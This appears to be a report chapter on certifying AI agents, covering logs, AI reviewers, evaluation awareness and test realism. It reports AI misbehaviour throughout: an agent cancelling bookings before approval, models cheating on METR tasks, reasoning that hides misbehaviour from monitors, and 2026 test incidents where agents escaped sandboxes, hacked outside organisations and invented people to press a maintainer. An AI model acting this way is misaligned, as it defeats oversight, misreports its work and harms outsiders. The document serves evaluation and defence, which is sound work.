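The log also needs to identify who or what answered a request for approval. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions 81 percent of the time. But 27 percent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. A log that recorded only "reply received" would make these runs look authorised.

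AISI found that up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long cybersecurity runs. An evaluator who didn't notice the gaps might conclude that the agent had never considered breaking a rule, when the relevant passages were missing.

Records of what the evaluator's staff did are separate from the agent's logs. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that show who connected to the developer's servers, which files they opened and what operations they performed. These trails help a developer investigate a leak, and could help show that a certifier ran the tests it claimed. They don't show whether the agent behaved well, but they can explain an odd result, such as one caused by a tester editing a hotel page during a run. The contract determines who may keep or publish either kind of record.

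### An approval that came too late

Suppose a traveller asks the agent to find a cheaper hotel. According to the autonomy case, the agent never cancels a booking without approval. The agent reports that it cancelled the old room and booked a new one, and that the user approved both. The new room is cheaper, the dates are right, and the user did say yes. A tester who read only the final message would pass the run.

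The log of this invented run contains six entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05:02 | The agent asks whether to cancel the old room and book the cheaper one |
| 14:05:04 | The agent calls the cancellation tool with the old booking's number |
| 14:05:06 | The hotel's system confirms the cancellation |
| 14:05:49 | The user replies yes |
| 14:06:03 | The user presses the button on the confirmation screen, and the payment goes through |
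| 14:06:10 | The agent reports that it has finished |

The agent cancelled the room 45 seconds before the user replied, so a refusal would have come too late. This run alone disproves the claim that the agent never cancels without approval, even though the traveller got what they wanted.

The log also helps the developer find the fault. The payment was safe because the scaffold blocked it until the user pressed the button. For cancellations, the developer had relied on training the model to ask, and nothing made the agent wait for an answer. The developer could fix this by adding a confirmation screen for cancellations.

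### How reading the logs can change the result

METR (2026) had a larger version of this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

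METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

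METR's standard method counts these runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

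The same issue had come up with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that the model's time horizon in METR's tests was about 13 hours at first, but fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and removed successes that came from exploiting the test.

The choice matters just as much when an agent has to reach a pass mark. Suppose the travel agent must complete 80 percent of its tasks. It completes 43 of 50, but the logs show that in six of those 43 it found the expected itinerary in a file the testers had left on an imitation website. If the evaluator counts those six as successes, the agent scores 86 percent and passes. If it discards them, the agent scores 37 out of 44, or 84 percent, and still passes. If it counts them as failures, the agent scores 74 percent and fails. The evaluator should therefore choose a rule before testing, because afterwards it will know which rule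 gives the result the developer wants.

The evaluator should also publish the number of runs affected. METR believes the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so some of these failures may be due to a badly written test. Keeping the full instructions in the log lets others check for this.

### When an AI model reviews the logs

People can't read thousands of long logs, so evaluators increasingly use AI models as reviewers. OpenAI tested this approach on Astra with an evaluation suite first published in 2025. Astra carried out a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated. Depending on the test, the reviewer was given only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI compared the reviewer's answers with known answers. The reviewer did substantially better with the reasoning,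 alone or combined with the actions and outputs, than with the actions and outputs alone.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes would matter a lot in an autonomy certificate. One set of tasks tested whether a model got consent before acting. On two runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer missed a violation because it was confused about whether approval had come before the code ran, or about which actions needed approval, such as whether saving a draft counted as making the change. In some of Astra's runs, the user had given approval in a later message that the reviewer couldn't see. Reviewers also wrongly flagged honest runs in which the model had tried a shortcut and then removed it.

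These examples suggest dividing the work between ordinary software and an AI reviewer. Software can compare the time of each cancellation with the time of the user's reply, and would catch the early cancellation in the invented log every time. An AI reviewer is more useful for judging whether the agent's question was misleading, or whether "fine, whatever" counted as approval. The autonomy case should also define which actions need approval, because no reviewer can consistently apply a rule with unclear boundaries.

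People still need to check the logs that an AI reviewer flags. Suppose 20 of 3,000 logs contain a skipped approval. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will flag about 78 logs, 18 of them correctly. People then read 78 logs instead of 3,000, but two skipped approvals remain in the logs they don't read.

The evaluator won't know that the number is two. If people read 300 of the unflagged logs and find no violations, up to 1 percent of all the unflagged logs, or about 29, could still contain one. A better check is to insert 100 logs with known violations, without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many it catches. The inserted violations need to resemble real ones, or the reviewer's score will be too high.

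### What the chain of thought can prove

An agent's logged reasoning can reveal a problem that its actions don't. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI notes that in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model realised it was being tested for alignment. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

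An agent's reasoning is useful evidence but not a complete account of what caused an action, so an evaluator can't safely conclude from innocent reasoning that the action had an innocent cause. In some of OpenAI's medical questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave an explanation in its reasoning that seemed independent of that opinion. The travel agent might similarly choose a hotel because an advertisement on the page praised it, then give the location as its reason.

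Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the Astra model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", meaning that reviewers find it harder to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra's reasoning is often shorter and is less likely to include incriminating information.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI asked models to solve a problem while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 percent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug and still gave the right answer.

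AISI tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same success rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Deciding to skip an approval takes far less thought than a half-hour mathematics problem, so an agent could plausibly make that decision without writing down any reasoning.

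OpenAI concludes that evaluators need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, but it gives several reasons for caution about these results. The most worrying ones come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It reports that Astra generally respects safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. In several of these tests, reviewers that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly all the misbehaviour, though they did poorly at detecting deliberate underperformance.

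Astra's looped design passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people eventually couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

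Given this uncertainty, the certifier should base a pass on what the agent did, even if its reasoning contains nothing suspicious. If the agent writes that it will cancel before the user can object, though, the certifier has good grounds to investigate and perhaps refuse a certificate.

### Minimum access for three claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends access in proportion to an audit's scope and the level of assurance it seeks. On that principle, complete logs of the finished product are more useful than the model's internals for certifying that an AI travel agent asks before it pays. That claim concerns visible actions, so the evaluator doesn't need the internals.

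To test whether an agent resists hostile instructions in web pages, the evaluator also needs to control the pages and see which defence stopped each attack. If a filter blocked every attack, the model might still have obeyed one that the filter missed. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an attack succeeds. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of such attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 99.79 percent, an attacker would still have about a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and about 88 percent in 1,000. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the evaluator made and how much the attackers knew.

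Showing that an agent lacks a dangerous capability requires the most access, because the evaluator has to rule out other explanations for a low score. The agent may have refused, had a poor scaffold, run out of budget or underperformed on purpose. Even with white-box access, the evaluator can conclude only that it did not find the capability with the methods and time it had.

The table lists a reasonable minimum for each claim. The first two rows require the release configuration, but the third requires a version that most customers would never see.

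| Claim | Agent to test | Logs and other access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It asks before paying | The release configuration, with its normal prompts, tools, permissions and controls | Tool calls, approvals and replies, timestamps and card records; code for the payment controls; reasoning is helpful but not essential | Enough for the number of runs the claim requires, plus a repeat on the final version |
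| It resists hostile instructions in web pages | The release configuration, plus a copy whose filters the evaluator can switch off | Control of the test pages; full page contents and later actions; filter responses; reasoning where available | Enough for attackers to adapt after each failure; about 20 business days for a new agent |
| It lacks a dangerous capability | A version without refusals or safeguards, with the strongest practical scaffold and a large budget | Full logs with original reasoning; fine-tuning; the developer's own test results; internals if deliberate underperformance is a serious concern | At least 20 business days, and longer for white-box methods |

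## Whether an agent behaves under test as it does in use

An evaluator with complete logs, a month of access and the release configuration could still certify behaviour that customers would never see. The travel agent might ask for approval before every payment during the test because the requests were simple, the tester always replied within seconds, or the model had detected that the trips were not real. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much beyond the settings that evaluators tested.

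### Four kinds of realism

A test can be realistic in its tasks, its users, its environment and its consequences. Realistic tasks are the trips people request, including dull and vaguely worded ones. Realistic users change their minds, take an hour to reply, or approve a payment without reading it. The environment is the websites, tools and error messages the agent encounters. Consequences are the effects outside the test, such as a hotel holding a room or money leaving an account.

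A test can be realistic in some respects and not in others. A perfect copy of a hotel site is of limited use if the only test user is an engineer who types in complete sentences, because many real travellers don't. An evaluator may also prefer to leave out real consequences, since a charge to a dummy card shows just as clearly that the agent paid without asking.

Evaluators can build a test in four main ways, and they often combine them.

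| Method | How it works for the travel agent | What it reveals | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated services | An AI model writes the hotel site's responses and plays the traveller | Behaviour in rare situations, such as a fare that doubles at the checkout | Low for each run | Implausible responses give the test away |
| Copies of real services | The evaluator builds working imitation sites that accept dummy cards | Whole bookings, including charges outside the payment tool | High, because real sites keep changing | The copy lacks a feature that causes failures in use |
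| Replayed user sessions | The new agent continues conversations that customers had with an older one | How often ordinary failures occur | Low for each session, if the data exists | Loss of customers' privacy; out-of-date requests |
| Live systems | The agent uses real hotel sites and a real card | Faults that nobody thought to copy | High, because people must supervise the runs | Harm to hotels, travellers and bystanders |

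The quality of a simulation depends heavily on the model that runs it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the users and writes the tool results for the model under test. The researchers found that without enough guidance, the simulating model could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return results that looked obviously fake, or behave unlike any real user.

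### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. The simplest measure is how often the model mentions a test in its messages or chain of thought, usually as counted by an AI judge. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge. The judge gives 10 out of 10 if the model states that it is in a test and explains how it knows, and at least 7 if the model states that it is role-playing. It ignores anything the tester had already told the model.

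The judge also counts remarks from abandoned attempts. Petri lets the simulating model return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, which it often does after the tested model refuses or mentions a test. An evaluator who scored only the final attempts would therefore underestimate how often the tested model was aware of being tested.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so some evaluators ask it directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete logs of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched its chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming". Metagaming is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score the model. The conventional tests in the comparison included mathematics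 questions, coding tasks and scenarios that give a model a reason to deceive.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the log as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning considers oversight or scoring | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of runs, even in the alignment tests. Counting such remarks therefore misses many tests that the model can recognise. The usual clue was the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

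Some real use also looks like a test. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests mostly involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. An evaluator should therefore compare awareness in a test with awareness in ordinary use, instead of expecting none. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model called Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Its developers think this may help it resist such attempts.

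Evaluators can also change the cues and see whether the behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists pairs of introductions in which one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the travel agent the same 1,000 bookings under each introduction. The agent skips approval four times when told that it is being tested and 15 times when told that the traveller is real. If the introduction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so the agent probably behaves better when it expects a test. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent may not believe the introduction, particularly if the hotel site looks fake.

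Awareness of being tested can change a good deal during training and between models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. But newer models don't always mention testing more often. In Souly and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it could reason first, compared with 17.1 percent for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. When asked directly, the Opus version was slightly better at distinguishing the tests from real use, so it may have noticed them just as often but mentioned them less.

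According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched".

### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model that notices a test may still behave as it would if it hadn't noticed. In Apollo's test for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.5 often showed signs of recognising the test, but showed none in Apollo's comparison samples. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100 percent on two versions of the test and 99.6 percent on a related task, so there was little sign that it held back.

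Good behaviour in a test the agent recognises is harder to interpret. If the travel agent asks for approval before every payment, it may always do so, or only when it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects a test in half of the test runs and always asks in those, but fails to ask in 2 percent of the others. The evaluator would measure a failure rate of 1 percent. If the agent suspected a test only 5 percent of the time with real customers, its failure rate in use would be 1.9 percent, nearly double. The evaluator could correct for this by counting only the runs without suspicion, but would have to know which those were.

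An agent's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a result much less if it is equally common in testing and in use, because the distortion comes from cues that only the test contains. Souly and colleagues argue that if real users make the same strange requests as the evaluator, those requests will arouse about the same suspicion in both settings, and the test will still represent use.

An agent that thinks it is being tested doesn't always behave better. If it mistakes a real website for an imitation, it may do things to the site that it would otherwise refuse to do, as happened in cybersecurity tests in 2026.

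### A simulation that models mistook for real use

Souly and colleagues tested how convincing a simulation can be by comparing one with logs of their co-workers at AISI using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model summarised the task in each log, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulation that copied Claude Code's tools and the way it managed information.

The researchers then showed models one real log and one simulated log, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62 percent of the time. They also compared their simulation with the basic version of Petri on a different set of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like 74 percent of the time.

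The simulation was less convincing when the task was one the model would hardly ever receive in use, because realistic tools can't make such a request look ordinary. In the main tests, the model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Even with the improved simulation, every model in the comparison judged logs from these tests to be more test-like than logs from real use.

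The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model inclined to sabotage might attempt it only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

These results are fairly encouraging for certifying a travel agent's everyday behaviour. People often book weekends in Lisbon, so a request for one shouldn't make the agent suspect a test. A scenario that tempts the agent to misuse a passport number would be much harder to make believable. The evidence is also limited to coding, and the real logs came from one organisation using one model.

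### Tests made from real conversations

Evaluators with access to customers' conversations can test a model on those instead of inventing tasks or users. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the rates served as forecasts for the new model. After release, the same graders checked the forecasts against real conversations with that model. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

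When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, the researchers could also compare the method with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. The replays got the direction right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts.

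For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release gave better forecasts than the difficult prompts did. The replays came closer than this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories and were no better overall. They were more useful where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 11 such categories, and the replays came closer in eight of them.

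The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been differences between the replay software and the software that served customers. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The tests drew on real tasks and users, but the environment wasn't realistic enough.

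The environment is harder to reproduce for an agent because the agent's actions depend on other systems. A hotel room that was free during the original conversation may be gone by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased agent use the real hotel site could also cause the harm the evaluator is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues addressed this problem by having an AI model simulate the tool results. They gave it the original log, a copy of the relevant code from the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on logs of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model then compared real and simulated versions of the same work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5 percent of the time, almost the rate expected from guessing,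 when the simulator had all of it.

Replayed ChatGPT conversations also gave the model few signs that it was being tested. All three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

The method can find only the failures that the sampled conversations provoke. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Each ChatGPT replay also covered only one reply, so it couldn't show how a traveller would react to a bad suggestion or what the agent would do next. The researchers report that preliminary trials with several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were testing a chatbot, so the result may not hold for agents.

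#### Why outside evaluators rarely get the data

OpenAI could run these tests because it already held the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that companies usually can't share users' conversations with outside evaluators because they are private. They therefore tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT.

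WildChat worked surprisingly well for ordinary conversation. Across three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Hiding the chain of thought from the graders, as an outside evaluator might have to, made the forecasts only somewhat worse.

The method worked much less well for the behaviour of agents. Sheahan and Carroll identified six types of misbehaviour closely connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a task is complete or lying about tools. The forecasting errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other types. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, whereas a single booking might take a dozen messages and visits to several sites. Sheahan and Carroll would like AI companies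 to check public collections of agent sessions, shared with users' consent, against their private data.

In the meantime, an established developer could replay sessions from an older version of its travel agent on its own servers. The evaluator would choose the sample and write the grading instructions, but would receive only the totals. This would protect travellers' privacy, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the replay honestly. A new company has no old sessions, but it could pay volunteers to plan their real trips with the private test agent. The sample would be smaller, but the evaluator could see all of it.

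### Three tests that reached outsiders

Between April and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked or tried to deceive people and organisations that had no part in the tests. All three wanted to find out how well the models could hack, so they had switched off some of the protections in customers' versions.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test that the company meant to be closed. The agents worked on virtual computers without internet access but could install software through a shared internal service. That service was a weak point, and the agents got past the controls and broke into Hugging Face.

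Many of the tasks may have been impossible, which contributed to the problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The agents' reasoning about the test also made matters worse. Most of them already had the correct answer but believed that the scoring would check how they had found it, and in many cases this led them to continue the attack. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

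OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. It believes its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on these tests. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

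OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during such tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves with customers. Likewise, a certificate for the finished product would be little evidence of how the same model behaves with its protections removed, which is how developers often run models in their own tests.

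OpenAI has since isolated its test computers more strongly. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. OpenAI kept many tests and training runs of its Astra models paused until they could meet stricter security requirements.

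#### Anthropic

The test environment for Anthropic's agents had an internet connection, so they could get online without breaking out. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular. The prompt had also told the agents that their environment was a simulation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that in six of them, agents had broken into a total of three organisations.

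The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but it continued each time. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems.
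- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, realised later in the run that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic points out that cybersecurity exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. More convincing imitation websites therefore give an agent more reason to treat a real website as another imitation.

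The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the company had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits before release did not indicate such severe misalignment. It has added a test that puts the agent in a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

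Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had resumed them with new safeguards. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training.

#### The AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models in July 2026. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project, and it invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no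 evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI noticed the unusual traffic through its general security monitoring, but had no system for watching the test as it ran.

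AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The results are also hard to turn into a failure rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and other material on the software site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

AISI is now restricting internet access in its cybersecurity tests, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

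### Choosing between closed and open tests

An open test has the advantage of containing fewer signs of artificiality, but a real connection doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. During the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 was using the real internet when it concluded that it was in a simulation. An evaluator who opens a test may therefore expose outsiders to harm and still not learn how the agent behaves when it believes its actions are real.

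The risk also depends on which version of the agent is being tested. Evaluators need a version with its safeguards off to test dangerous capabilities, and it should almost always run in a closed environment with live monitoring. The release version of an AI travel agent is less dangerous because its safeguards are on, and the developer plans to give it to customers within weeks anyway.

Some live testing of the travel agent is probably worthwhile, because a real hotel site might charge a saved card in a way that nobody thought to reproduce in the closed tests. The evaluator could wait until the agent had passed those tests, then have it make a few refundable bookings at hotels that had agreed to take part. A low spending limit, a network that reaches only those hotels' sites, and a person who can stop the run would limit the harm from mistakes.

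In both kinds of test, the evaluator should state the limits of the task and give the agent an acceptable way to fail. In all three incidents, agents had trouble completing a task as intended and looked for other ways to do it. A travel-booking agent with internet access might likewise book a room on the real hotel site if the imitation one crashed. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. Such instructions needn't reveal that the agent is being tested, because a travel company could reasonably tell its agent to use only listed sites and to report any booking it couldn't complete.

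The table suggests a design for each of five claims that a certificate might make.

| Claim | Suitable design | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It asks before paying | Ordinary requests on copied sites, then a few refundable bookings on live ones | Customers may make requests that the test lacked |
| It resists hostile instructions in web pages | Closed copies of real sites, with and without the hostile text | Attackers may use methods that the testers didn't try |
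| It stops when it can't finish a task | Closed sites with deliberate faults, and a permitted way to report failure | The agent may recognise that the fault is deliberate |
| It makes ordinary mistakes no more often than a stated rate | Replays of recent customer sessions with simulated tool results | Customers' requests may change, and rare failures may not appear |
| It lacks a dangerous capability | A closed simulation with safeguards off | The model may underperform on purpose |

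### Comparing test results with use

The most direct way to show that a test predicts how an agent behaves in use is to make forecasts before release and check them afterwards. The evaluator would first record the expected rate of each failure and choose a grading method, then apply the same method to customers' sessions with the same version of the agent. Williams and colleagues check whether they overlooked any important misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was to the real rate.

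The forecasts should include some behaviour that the evaluator expects to change. If a new version of the travel agent behaves almost exactly like the old one, even a poor test will appear to predict its behaviour well. The evaluator can guard against this, as Williams and colleagues did, by comparing its forecasts with the assumption that nothing will change.

When a forecast fails, replaying real sessions can help to find the reason. Suppose the evaluator predicts 20 unapproved payments per 10,000 bookings, and customers experience 60. The evaluator could replay a sample of the new customers' sessions with the released agent in the original test environment. If the replay produces about 60 failures per 10,000, the environment was probably adequate, and the original requests were unlike those of real customers. If it produces about 20, the requests weren't the problem. Either the test environment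 lacked something that causes failures in use, or the agent recognised the test and behaved better. Comparing evaluation awareness in the replays and in the customers' sessions would help to separate these explanations.

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI's largest errors arose where the replay software differed from the real product. An evaluator of travel agents would need to build a separate record of forecasts and results, and would have to issue its first certificates before it had one.

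## How secrecy limits testing and publication

A record of forecasts and results would convince outsiders only if the evaluator could publish the failures it found and the developer hadn't trained the agent on the test tasks. But developers often treat details of failures as confidential, and the tasks usually pass through the developers' servers, so developers could train on them. Protecting both sides' secrets limits what an evaluator can test and what a buyer can find out.

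### What developers stand to lose

A competitor could learn a good deal from a single log of the AI travel agent. The log contains the system prompt, which the developer may have spent months refining, and shows which companies supply the agent's tools and what the scaffold does when a tool fails. If the developer shares the chain of thought, the log also contains reasoning from a model that no competitor has seen. With several thousand such logs, a competitor could copy the prompts or train its own model to imitate the reasoning.

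Attackers would be more interested in the evaluator's notes on safeguards. Suppose testers find that the filter for hidden instructions reads only the first part of a long hotel web page. Until the developer fixes this, anyone with the notes knows where on the page to hide instructions.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. It warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people exploit those safeguards. It also expects assessors to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it.

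Evaluators' security is a reasonable concern. Thieves stole an access key from METR, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. But OpenAI's agents also escaped from one of the company's own tests that summer, so the problem isn't limited to outside evaluators.

Secrecy is a particular concern when one evaluator serves several companies, because someone who has seen an expensive training method fail at one company cannot easily forget it when talking to engineers at another. In February and March 2026, for example, METR ran a pilot with four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

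Evaluators accept much of this argument. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and "very reasonable" for them to check a report for accidental leaks. A developer that didn't trust evaluators to keep secrets would show them very little. But a person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The code for the travel agent's payment controls, for example, could easily be both.

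### Keeping the test tasks private

Evaluators need to keep test tasks secret because a test is much less informative once the agent has practised on it. Suppose the travel agent completes 70 percent of the bookings it hasn't seen before, and the pass mark is 80 percent. If the developer trains it on a third of the test tasks and it then gets all of those right, it will score 80 percent and pass, but it will still complete only 70 percent of customers' bookings.

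Secret test tasks can enter the developer's training data without anyone cheating. When the agent runs on the developer's servers, copies of the tasks may end up in error reports and the records the company keeps to detect misuse. An engineer who later collects difficult bookings from these for training may not know that an evaluator wrote some of them.

Under a no-retention term, the developer processes the evaluator's requests without keeping them. For an agent, the term has to cover the results of tool calls as well as the prompts, since an imitation hotel page can reveal the test as easily as the traveller's request can. The term also conflicts with the monitoring that developers introduced after the incidents of 2026, because staff can't investigate an attack without logs. As a compromise, the developer's monitors could read each run as it happens, while the evaluator keeps the only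 complete log and releases it after a serious alert.

A promise not to train on the tasks is weaker but easier for the developer to accept, since it can still keep the logs for security. Outsiders can partly check this by putting a "canary" in each task, meaning a random string that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, the task was probably in its training data. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the developer kept its promise, because the developer may have removed the strings, or its staff may have read the tasks and written similar ones.

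Held-back tasks provide better evidence. The evaluator could write 200 tasks, divide them at random, and use only one half in the first test. When the certificate is due for renewal, the evaluator runs both halves. If the agent completes 85 of the 100 old tasks but only 70 of the 100 held-back ones, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time. The random division matters because tasks written later might be harder.

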